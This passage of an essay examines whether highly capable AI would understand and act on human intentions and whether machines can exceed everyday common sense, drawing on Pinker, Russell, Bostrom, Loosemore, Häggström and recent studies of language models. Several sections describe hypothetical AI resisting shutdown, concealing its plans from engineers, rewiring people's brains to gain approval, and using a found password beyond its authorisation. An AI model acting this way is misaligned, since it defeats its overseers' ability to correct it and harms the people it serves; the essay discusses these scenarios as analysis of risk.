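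A more serious exception is a machine that works with people. A system that only designs proteins, or only finds flaws in software, can have enormous effects through its users, who can deal with the suppliers and the brothers. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable system without general intelligence could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. The practical argument therefore applies to machines that pursue large goals on their own, where it is hard to fault.

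### Too clever to misunderstand

The safety argument is a response to stories about machines that take their instructions literally. In one, a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, a machine told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip.

Pinker calls these stories self-refuting because they require designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also require a machine that can work out how to rewire brains yet causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". In the Future of Life Institute conversation, he added that even stupid artefacts serve more than one aim. Engineers who want a car to get from A to B quickly also install brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter.

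The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made a similar objection in 2006, in an exchange that Loosemore recounts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had imagined an AI that learns from pictures to value smiling human faces and then fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human one.

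Loosemore develops this argument furthest. He calls the machine with the dopamine drip the Maverick Nanny, and he thinks the story depends on a hidden assumption, the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". According to this doctrine, a machine cannot treat evidence against its conclusions as a sign that its reasoning went wrong.

Any capable machine would know many reasons to doubt its conclusions. Abstract terms such as "happiness" have no sharp boundary. Its probabilities contain errors, and its limited resources force it to cut searches short, sometimes at a point that affects the answer. So when the engineers tell the Nanny that they never intended a drip, and that only a design error could have led to one, it has good reason to believe them. If it replies that it doesn't care, it is acting as though it were infallible while knowing that it isn't. Loosemore thinks no coherent intelligence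 could tolerate this contradiction. He predicts that the machine would redesign itself to take more of the context into account.

He also doubts that anyone will build a human-level machine like those in the stories, which reason by logic from explicit goal statements. He describes an alternative in which many small elements adjust to one another until together they satisfy a large number of weak constraints, so that no single goal statement can ruin everything. He noted in 2014 that the only human-level minds in existence, those of about seven billion people, were of this second kind.

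### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

In these stories, a system achieves the goal its designers gave it in a way they did not foresee and would hate. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation. An article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) works through the examples in his book *Superintelligence*. In one, the goal is to make us smile, and the system paralyses everyone's face into a grin because this is more reliable and much more efficient than telling jokes.

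The programmers could anticipate this and tell the machine to make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles, but it could then stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they change the goal to making us happy, the machine could still satisfy it in a way they didn't intend, by implanting electrodes in our pleasure centres and leaving them switched on.

According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, a superintelligence whose goal is to make us smile would know what we meant by that goal, but wouldn't act on it because doing what we meant was never its goal.

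The same thing happens among people. Suppose a landlord writes "no cats or dogs" into a lease, and the tenant moves in with a goat despite knowing what the landlord meant. If the landlord explained that the clause was supposed to cover all large animals, the tenant would learn nothing new and would keep the goat.

This also answers much of Loosemore's argument. Suppose a machine scores each plan by the number of people it will keep smiling. A comedy channel scores ten million, and paralysing everyone's face into a smile scores eight billion. When the engineers protest, the machine becomes certain that they wanted people to be cheerful. Neither score changes, because the protest is evidence of what the engineers wanted and the scores count only smiling people. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply to Loosemore, makes the same distinction. The machine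 understands the protests, but its behaviour stays the same because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers wanted. A machine aware of its own fallibility might recheck whether the paralysis will last, but Loosemore had a different kind of doubt in mind.

The protest could matter in a different way, because engineers who can switch the machine off can prevent all those smiles. Russell argues that a machine doesn't need any wish to stay alive to resist being switched off, because it can predict that it would then fail at its objective. A machine that understood people well would be more dangerous here, since it would foresee the protest and might say nothing about its plan until it was too late to stop.

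Loosemore proposes that designers include code that checks the machine's plans against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had also thought this an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains first.

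Loosemore and his critics seem to be describing different machines. If the machine must get approval before it does anything, then it must get approval before rewiring a brain, and Loosemore is right. If approval is just another quantity to maximise, rewiring is an efficient way to get more of it. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary machine of the second kind, which steers events towards futures that score well. A future scores terribly if the user presses a regret button. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on them. Intelligence doesn't turn the second kind of machine into the first, so somebody has to build the first kind on purpose.

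Some writers on AI safety also argue that designers set a machine's goal at the beginning, when they understand human values imperfectly and the machine hardly understands them at all. The machine may later understand those values better than the designers do, but by then it will be pursuing the goal they gave it, and it will have no reason to replace that goal with the one they should have given it. The designers also can't ask the finished machine how to write the program it will develop from, because they have to write that program first.

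In their conversation, Russell replies that Pinker uses "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish. A machine that was intelligent in that sense would pose no problem, but nobody has explained how to build one. Russell prefers to discuss a machine that is extremely good at achieving whatever objective it has. Giving it many goals, like the car with its brakes, doesn't remove the difficulty, because a list of goals still only ranks possible futures and will always leave something out. Nobody thinks to specify the colour of the sky, yet many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. A machine will often push whatever the list omits to an extreme if that helps even slightly to achieve a listed goal.

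He is also sceptical about relying on tests. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault that made it get some divisions wrong.

Pinker answered that a machine pursuing one goal at any cost would be "self-evidently unintelligent", and that no one would put it in charge of anything. Russell doesn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligence will destroy humanity either. He thinks there would probably be early warnings, and that people would respond with restrictions or a better design. But he credits this to the people who point out how things could fail, not to the machine's good sense.

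The roboticist Rodney Brooks holds a version of the floor view close to Pinker's. He thinks a program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people set for it would also understand the problems it was causing them. Russell accepts that the machine may well be aware of these problems, but it has no reason to treat them as problems because they matter to people and its objective leaves them out.

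Pinker's own essay supplies a premise for this reply. Arguing against the idea that clever machines would want to dominate us, he writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If so, interpreting an intention is not the same as wanting to fulfil it. He can't consistently treat intelligence and goals as separate when he dismisses power-hungry machines but as linked when he dismisses literal-minded ones. His better argument is that engineers develop technology gradually and test it for safety as they go. That may be true, but it doesn't depend on the machines having common sense.

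All of these replies are compatible with the practical argument. Bostrom's smile machine knows how brains control faces, and Russell's machine foresees that someone will try to switch it off. The disagreement is only over whether understanding people leads to doing what they want. A burglar who sees post piling up behind a front door uses common sense to infer that the house is empty, but he does so in order to rob it. A machine could likewise predict the majority's opinion every time and never act on it.

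### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think the argument that superintelligent AI is dangerous contains a mistake. They reconstruct it from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, here meaning a risk of human extinction.

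They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

Müller and Cannon think that using one meaning of intelligence throughout doesn't help. A general intelligence can reflect on its goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. A purely instrumental intelligence might never ask, but then it isn't clear how it would become a threat, since a Go program considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. If it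 can realise that, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it wouldn't also ask whether winning at Go matters.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++. In the usual stories, the program can realise that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it apparently can't realise that stabbing its opponent would hurt and that it should therefore avoid doing so, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary.

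Häggström (2021) gives the best reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A thought is accessible to a machine in one sense if the machine can consider it, and in a stronger sense if the machine can conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider every thought on the list. But intelligence also involves rejecting falsehoods, so a more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine that values only winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false from its point of view.

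If this is right, the line is not arbitrary. A superintelligence would know that stabbing its opponent would hurt them, since that is a fact about people. But this gives it a reason to avoid the stabbing only if it cares whether people are hurt. Most of the thoughts that Müller and Cannon say are out of bounds depend on caring about something besides Go.

Häggström also explains why reflecting on a goal need not change it. Suppose a machine that maximises paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its original goal.

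There are exceptions. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promise 10^17 paperclips if it does. The first machine would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

Häggström concedes a gap in this argument. There might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover, and discovering them might compel the agent to act on them. The paperclip machine would then presumably change its goal. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that his appeal to stable goals is slightly circular, since it assumes the combination is false.

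The argument works only if all three of its steps are true. Someone who gave moral truth a 50% chance of existing, and each later step a 50% chance if the previous ones held, would give all three only a 12.5% chance. Even if all three held, people might not be safe, because it might be objectively right to replace them with something that feels more pleasure.

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do reflect on their goals and change them. Häggström suggests that this may be a symptom of confusion about what we want, and that the machine is rigid because it has no such confusion. That seems a little hasty, because people have many vague, conflicting goals, and thinking about them is partly how they find out which ones matter. A machine with one precise goal doesn't need to do this. A machine whose goals came from training on human writing might have a similar jumble of them, and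 reflection could then change what it does. Müller and Cannon's objection is therefore weaker against the machines in the thought experiments than against machines that resemble us.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that writers on AI risk defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible in theory, then use it as though it showed that hostile AI was likely. The objection is fair against anyone who uses the thesis to estimate the danger, but it doesn't help Pinker or Loosemore, whose arguments require intelligence to rule out the absurd behaviour. A machine that is both highly intelligent and literal-minded only has to be possible to be a counterexample.

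### What language models changed

In the older stories, designers had to write the goal in code or train a program to recognise it, long before the machine understood ordinary language. In a typical example from Yudkowsky, a face recogniser trained on a million pictures might still accept a molecular smiley face if none of them showed one.

Language models can explain what people mean by happiness, and why a dopamine drip doesn't count, even though nobody has yet built a superintelligence. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that these models already understand what people mean.

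One answer is that nobody disputed that a machine could understand people, since Bostrom's smile machine does. But in Bostrom's story, the machine gains this understanding after its designers have fixed its goal. If a system that understands human wishes well already exists, the designers can use it to set the goal. For instance, they might have a language model judge which plans people would endorse, and train a more capable system to produce such plans. The objection that understanding comes too late is then much weaker.

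The judge can still approve a plan that people would not endorse. It learned from examples, so it may be wrong about a plan unlike any of them, and a capable planner that searches for high scores will tend to find any such mistakes. This is the same problem as the smiley faces, but with a far better recogniser. Experiments are needed to find out how much better it must be.

Comparing a model's answers about its values with its actions is a better test than asking alone, because a correct answer shows only that the model knows what to say. Suppose researchers ask a model, in 100 different wordings, whether an assistant may use a password it comes across in a colleague's notes, and the model says no 98 times. They then give it 100 tasks that it could finish faster by using such a password, and it uses the password in 20 of them.

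That gap could have two causes. The model may not have noticed that the rule applied to the task, which would be a failure of common sense like that of the robot that forgets the spoon in the cup. Or it may have noticed and carried on. To tell these apart, the researchers could stop a copy of the model just before it used the password and ask whether that was allowed. If the copy said no in 15 of the 20 cases, a failure to notice would be a poor explanation for those 15. The test is imperfect, because the question itself might have drawn the copy's attention to the rule.

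In 2026 AI developers reported that some of their agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. Unless such a report includes evidence of whether the agent recognised the limit, readers cannot tell whether the agent failed to understand it or understood it and disregarded it.

### Which of the three arguments survive

The argument from the word "general" holds under most definitions, but it is only about what to call a machine. The practical argument holds for machines that work alone on large goals in the open world. It also weakens the safety argument, because a machine that must understand people well to carry out its plans will also be able to deceive them.

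Pinker and Loosemore's safety argument fails as stated, but changing the machine's goal can save part of it. Russell proposes a machine that is uncertain about what people want. Suppose it thinks "make us smile" is equally likely to refer to faces or to cheerfulness. It scores the facial plan at +10 if people meant faces and −100 if they meant cheerfulness, an average of −45, so it already has reason to hold back. When the engineers protest, it becomes 99% sure that they meant cheerfulness, and the average falls to −98.9.

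This machine treats a protest as evidence about its own goal, so understanding people better does make it safer. Russell does not claim to have solved the problem. People's preferences can change, and it might be easier for a machine to alter them than to satisfy them. The machine would need a way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable, and he says nobody yet knows where that line is.

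## Whether a machine can exceed common sense

A machine with exactly the same goals as people might still judge everyday matters no better than they do. On the ceiling view, nothing, however clever, could do better than common sense in such matters. People who hold this view can argue that manners are only conventions, that language models learn from human writing, that ordinary life is too unpredictable for anyone to master, or that people already handle everyday situations so well that hardly any room for improvement remains.

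### Rules that exist because people follow them

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. They define a norm as behaviour that a large group of strangers encourages through a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval. What a community finds appropriate depends on the situation and on people's roles, and it changes over time. It is also often arbitrary. For example, shaking hands with the left hand would work just as well as shaking with the right.

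Laws and proverbs put some norms into words, but others are hard to state as rules, such as how close to stand to somebody during a conversation. People still agree on when someone has broken them. One person acting alone can't change what is appropriate between strangers. If a machine decided that thirty centimetres was the ideal distance and sent a robot to stand there, the robot would be standing too close, and the machine would not have discovered a better distance.

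The ceiling argument is right for norms like this one, but only under the consensus standard, which defines the right answer as the one most people agree on. Even then, most individuals fall short of the ceiling. No traveller knows the right distance in every country, so a machine that did would do better than any traveller, though no better than locals in their own country. Between friends, what is appropriate also depends on their history. Leibo and colleagues mention friends who take turns paying for dinner, and a machine that kept a record of who paid last would get this right more often than the friends do.

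The outcome standard allows criticism of the norms themselves. Leibo and colleagues think that norms help people with different aims live together, mainly by preventing and settling conflicts, but that they can also stabilise bad behaviour. Suppose nobody in an office leaves before the manager, who stays until seven because she thinks her staff need her. Everyone would be better off going home at half past five. A machine could work this out, but telling one employee to leave early would be poor advice, since the others would frown on him and the norm would survive. It would be better to suggest that somebody talk to the manager.

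Leibo and colleagues are wary of going much further than this. They reject the idea that a society has a deep objective that everyone's better self would endorse, and they worry that building AI to serve such an objective would impose one group's values on the rest. This is a serious objection to applying the considered standard to a whole society, but it is weaker when a decision mainly concerns one person, such as the man who wants to give up his job to write.

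### Correct answers that most people reject

Much of common sense concerns facts rather than convention. Home cooks who think searing a steak seals in the juices are wrong, however many of them there are. It's less obvious how to find such mistakes from people's opinions alone.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person what they think the answer is and how they expect other people to answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

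Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they remember it as a large, historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. In an interview that RetailWire reported, McCoy said that about a third of a group of MIT students correctly answered no, while the predictions had put the figure at only 23%. "No" was therefore surprisingly popular, so the method selects it.

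The method works here because the two groups make different predictions. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital also know that many others don't, so they expect to be in the minority. People who believe it is Philadelphia expect most others to agree with them. The predicted number of yes votes is therefore very high, and the actual number is lower. Prelec and colleagues found that both groups were about equally confident, so giving more weight to confident answers would not have helped.

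Prelec and colleagues explain the idea by treating each person's answer as the toss of a biased coin. Suppose 60% of people say yes in the actual world, and 90% would say yes in a world where Philadelphia really was the capital. People know both figures but not which world they live in, so on average they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. Only 60% do, so yes is less popular than predicted and no is more popular. Prelec and colleagues prove that, if people reason ideally, their method always selects the best answer the available evidence allows.

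Real people don't reason ideally, so the method was also tested on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The improvement was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The method can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has, and it can go wrong if the evidence people share is misleading.

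The method would probably work for the steak, since a cook who knows the truth has usually noticed that other cooks don't. But it would be useless for manners. Suppose 95% of mourners say that laughing at the graveside is rude, after predicting that 98% would. "Not rude" is then the surprisingly popular answer, because 5% chose it and only 2% were expected to, but it is absurd. The method finds a fact that the votes reflect imperfectly, and for this question there is no fact apart from what the mourners think.

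A system trained on text might be able to do something similar, because writers who correct a common mistake often mention that it is common. The system would side with the majority if it only counted how often people assert something, but it might not if it also learned from remarks such as "most people think so, but".

### Learning from people and still beating them

A language model learns by predicting what people write, so it seems that it could at best equal them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show in *Transcendence* that this is true in one case, where a model learns from several experts and gives their answers in the same proportions as they did. Its expected score is then the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

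A model doesn't have to answer in those proportions, though. A setting called temperature controls how often it gives answers with lower probabilities. At a very low temperature it nearly always gives the most probable answer, which amounts to taking a majority vote among the people it learned from. If most of them are right and the rest are wrong in different ways, the right answer gets the most votes. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, individuals were right 75% of the time and the majority was right 86% of the time.

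Averaging does the same for numbers. Suppose three housemates estimate that the walk to the station takes 10, 14 and 18 minutes, and it really takes 13. The average of their estimates is 14, which is wrong by only one minute. An exact identity relates this error to theirs:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

The housemates are wrong by 3, 1 and 5 minutes. The squares of these errors are 9, 1 and 25, which average 11.67. The variance measures how much the estimates differ from one another. They lie 4, 0 and 4 minutes from their own average, so the variance is the average of 16, 0 and 16, which is 10.67. The squared error of the average estimate is therefore 11.67 − 10.67 = 1.

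The identity holds for any set of numbers. Each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. When we square and average these errors, the cross-terms cancel because the differences from the group's average add up to zero. The variance can't be negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error, though it can be larger than the best individual's. Here the housemate who said 14 did exactly as well as the group, but nobody would have known beforehand to ask her.

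Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training small models on the moves and results of online chess games, without giving them the rules. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. At a very low temperature, the first two played at a level of about 1500, well above any of the players in their training data. The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions where weaker players are likely to blunder. Different players blunder in different places, so the most common move is often sound.

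The third model did not surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger players' moves were less varied, and their measurements of the games support this. A player rated 1000 can be thought of as a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes alone don't explain the gap between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. They also stress that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. That limit matters less in everyday life than in mathematics, because avoiding a mistake like leaving the shopping on the bus doesn't take a new idea.

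Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, followed this up with invented facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who were each right about some of the facts, had them write short texts, and trained a language model on those texts. When 100 experts were each right about 20% of the facts, and independently wrong about the rest, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were spread over many possibilities, so the correct answer was usually the most common.

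A model can also do better than its sources by relying on different people for different subjects. Abreu and colleagues found that this works when there are enough experts and they write mainly about what they know. People who have never repaired a boiler seldom publish instructions for it, which helps a model learn about boilers. Everyday topics are less favourable because people write about them whether or not they have good judgement. Almost everyone, for example, has something to say about bringing up children.

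A third possibility is that a machine combines facts that no single source contains together. One person may know that marzipan contains almonds, and another that a guest can't eat almonds. A machine that has learned both facts can warn the host about serving a marzipan cake.

### Errors that everyone shares

Now suppose there are roadworks that none of the housemates know about, so the walk takes 25 minutes. Their estimates are still 10, 14 and 18. The average squared error is now 131.67 and the variance is still 10.67, so the squared error of their average is 121, and the average is wrong by 11 minutes. Averaging removes the same amount of squared error as before, but most of the error remains because all three housemates share it, and asking a thousand more people who didn't know about the roadworks would not help.

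Voting can even make a shared error worse. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals whether various works were worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of answering correctly, but the majority of the panel was right only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, so each leaned towards a low price, and a majority vote counted this one consideration once for every panel member. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by requiring only about 25% of the votes, instead of 50%, for a high price.

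Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share the same misconceptions about a subject, so a model can't always rely on the majority. If nobody who wrote the training text knew better, no way of combining the text is likely to reveal the mistake.

But a machine can learn from more than text. The housemates or a phone in somebody's pocket could time the walk. A machine that compares thousands of predicted journey times with the actual times will detect the delay from the roadworks even if nobody mentions them. The objection that a machine can only match its sources therefore fails where errors differ from person to person or where the machine can check results itself. It is strongest for shared mistakes whose results are never measured.

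### How far ahead anyone can see

Checking results doesn't help much if they depend largely on chance. The best-known evidence that lives are hard to predict comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The challenge used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth. Researchers received nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected by the time the child was nine. They had to predict six things about the family when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

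The organisers scored predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everybody. 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many of them using machine learning. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average. A simple model that used four facts about each family did nearly as well as the best entries.

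Combining the entries barely improved accuracy. Salganik and colleagues found that even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. The identity for averages implies that combining predictions can reduce error only by the amount they differ, and these hardly differed.

Poor prediction does not seem to be limited to the six outcomes the organisers chose. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, this elaborate procedure typically did little better than a simple one.

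The survey *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) concludes from this that some individuals are hard to predict with any algorithm. But *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) holds that the Challenge doesn't show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, because larger datasets with more informative questions might allow better predictions.

Interviews with 40 of the families help to explain the disagreement. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) divides the error in a prediction into two parts. Learning error is the distance between the prediction and the true average outcome for everyone who looks identical in the data, and a better method can reduce it. Irreducible error arises because people who look identical in the data turn out differently, and only different data or a different question can reduce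 it.

A boy with the pseudonym Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement. No algorithm could have learned about the problem from data collected when he was nine, but his mother noticed it when he was 15. A girl with the pseudonym Bella began to struggle after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. This also happened after she was nine. "Irreducible" therefore means irreducible given what the forecaster knows at the time.

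Everyday judgement usually has the advantage here because it rarely requires a forecast six years ahead, and someone who is wrong about whether the pan will boil over can check again in a minute. The Challenge is relevant mainly to advice about long-term choices, such as which school to pick for a child.

Richer information sometimes helps even with those. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a study of British people born in 1958, made predictions from essays they had written, with results close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. But chance limits prediction even with good data. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers predicted who in the Netherlands would have a child within three years. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the best entry using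 survey data scored 0.76. The study simulated the chance involved in conception and pregnancy and put the highest achievable score at roughly 0.86 to 0.94, so a better method or better data might still improve on the best entry.

Limits on prediction apply to people too, and people may fall further short of them than a machine does. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that letting a machine-learning model make bail decisions instead of judges could reduce the number of people held before trial by 40% without any increase in crime. Nobody can predict very well what a particular defendant will do, but the machine only has to predict it better than the judge to be an improvement.

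### What nobody observes

A weakness of the bail estimate is that no one can observe what a person held in jail would have done if released. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes this kind of gap as a major obstacle to superhuman judgement. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fill the gap.

Suppose 100 households come to a street party and the organiser asks whether they want another one next year. Sixty reply, and 45 of them say yes. Support among all 100 could be anywhere from 45%, if the 40 silent households would all say no, to 85%, if they would all say yes. The range would be the same for a party of 10,000 households with the same proportions of yes, no and missing replies.

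The organiser can narrow the range by knocking on the silent households' doors, which produces a different kind of data. She can also assume that they think like the households that replied, in which case support is 75%, but they may be the ones that hated the music. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger.

A machine has the same two options. Dominitz and Manski see no indication that the machine learning now dominant in AI will handle missing data better than people do, and they worry that its usual ways of filling gaps may do more harm than good. Their warning is reasonable for machines that invent precise answers, but it doesn't show that human judgement is as good as it can get. Most people would conclude that three-quarters of the street wants another party. A machine that gave a range of 45% to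 85% and suggested knocking on some doors would show better judgement.

The same gap affects personal decisions. A woman who tells her friend that his novel isn't good enough never finds out what would have happened if she had kept quiet. Millions of similar stories would not show it either, because each person in them either spoke or kept quiet.

Dominitz and Manski also explain why there is often no single best choice. Decision theorists first rule out any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse. If two buses cost the same and stop at the same places, and one is always at least as quick and sometimes quicker, nobody should take the other. The remaining options usually do well in different circumstances. An umbrella, for example, is worth taking only if it rains. A machine can improve on people by noticing more of the bad options, or by supplying a credible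 probability of rain. Without such a probability, its choice may differ from a sensible person's but be no better.

Genewein and colleagues list several limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Some are physical, such as the speed of light, and others are logical, such as the fact that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. These are unlikely to matter in everyday situations. The limits on time and observation matter more, because some processes can't be sped up, and a machine can neither measure everything nor measure anything with perfect precision. For example, a dinner party host, however intelligent, can't know what a guest hasn't told anyone or make the guest decide sooner whether to come.

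Computational limits are also less of a problem than they might seem. Twelve people can sit round a table in nearly 40 million orders, which a computer can check one by one. With 40 people there are too many orders to check, but a computer can still find a very good arrangement. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often do far better than the worst-case limits suggest, and that it isn't easy to tell from these limits which abilities a superintelligence would lack.

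Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI may turn out to be a "normal technology". Its effects would be profound, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and societies would have time to adapt. This view would fit with a low limit on how far machines can exceed human judgement in everyday matters, since cleverer machines would then make little difference to much of life. But the view doesn't require such a limit. Smartphones have changed daily life without exceeding their owners' judgement, and a machine with much better judgement could spread slowly.

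### Where people are already nearly perfect

Ordinary adults hardly ever make mistakes in simple everyday tasks, such as pouring tea into a cup or leaving a room by the door. A machine can't score much higher than they do on such tasks, because a score can't exceed 100%. It can exceed them only by making fewer mistakes, being quicker, or being more consistent.

Fewer mistakes can still matter a great deal. Suppose a person makes 50 small practical decisions a day and gets 99.9% of them right, which works out to one mistake every 20 days. A machine that got 99.99% right would make one every 200 days, and its owner might barely notice the difference. But in a city of a million people, the same improvement would cut mistakes from 50,000 a day to 5,000, and some of these mistakes would involve dangers such as hot oil or a busy road.

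An improvement this small is hard to detect. In a test of 1,000 decisions, the machine would have about a 90% chance of making no mistakes and the person about a 37% chance, so a perfect score would be only weak evidence that the machine was better. The same problem arises in driving, where crashes are so rare per mile that a comparison requires an enormous number of miles.

A machine's speed matters when there is too little time to think, as when a child reaches for the handle of a saucepan, but much less when the delay comes from waiting for other people.

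Consistency is valuable because people often act less sensibly than they know how to. The same parent may be patient at breakfast and unreasonable at bedtime without having changed her mind. A machine doesn't get tired, and Genewein and colleagues point out that one can copy it exactly, including its memories. But exact copies that face the same situation will tend to make the same mistake. If a million households each asked their own copy how long to cook kidney beans, the answers would be nearly or exactly the same, so averaging them would remove almost none of the error. A million people would probably make more mistakes in total, but they would not all make the same one.

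### Which everyday judgements leave room for improvement

A machine has the most room to exceed common sense in practical matters that come up often, where people's errors vary and the result soon becomes clear. Examples include how long a journey will take, how much food to buy for eight people, and whether the milk is still safe. People are often wrong about these things, and a machine can combine their experience and check it against what happens.

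A machine could also do better than people in the many cases where they know the right answer but fail to act on it. They forget the oven, lose track of who is allergic to what, or answer a rude message while still angry. To avoid these mistakes, a machine would need a good memory and the ability to notice when to use it, but no special wisdom.

A machine could also exceed common sense by correcting false beliefs that most people share, though it would have to get the truth from measurements or from a minority who know better. Such a machine will sometimes seem to lack common sense, because it will disagree with nearly everyone.

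In matters of pure convention, a machine can know the rules of more communities than any person does and apply them more reliably, but it can't be more correct than the community itself. It can point out that a norm has bad results, though the members would still have to change it together.

Personal advice is the least certain case. A machine may know far more than a friend about how often first novels find a publisher, which could improve its advice, but it will still be poor at predicting what a particular writer's life will be like in six years. The advice also depends on what the writer cares about, and *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) gives some reason for caution about that. Four language models, all since superseded, predicted how satisfied people in 64 countries were with their lives. They were less accurate than ordinary statistical methods and made their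 largest errors about the least satisfied people, who are often the ones who most need good advice. Newer models may well do better.

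## How current models handle simple practical questions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's newest model scores 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that very few people could attempt. On a test of trick questions about ordinary situations, the same model seems to do about as well as a typical person with no special training, so its abilities are somewhat uneven. There is good evidence that models a few months older are more uneven, because they fail some questions that nearly every adult gets right.

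### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a simple practical question spread across social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the firm Opper AI then tested 53 models, and only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

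Some of the wrong answers were quite thorough. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one that called the question trickier than it sounds, then advised walking and said the only reason to drive would be difficulty walking.

To find out what was producing these answers, Li and colleagues took seven open-weight models, which are models whose developers publish the internal numbers so that anyone can run them. With such a model, researchers can read off how probable each next word is without waiting for the model to write anything. They gave each model the question, added the word "Final:", and calculated a score:

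s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model leans towards walking. At a score of 2.2, "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive", and at 13.8, nearly a million times. For a car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models leaned towards walking in all six wordings of the question, with average scores between 2.2 and 13.8. Li and colleagues also asked about filling the tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop. Across the three errands, the same six models together got 9 of 108 prompts right. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18.

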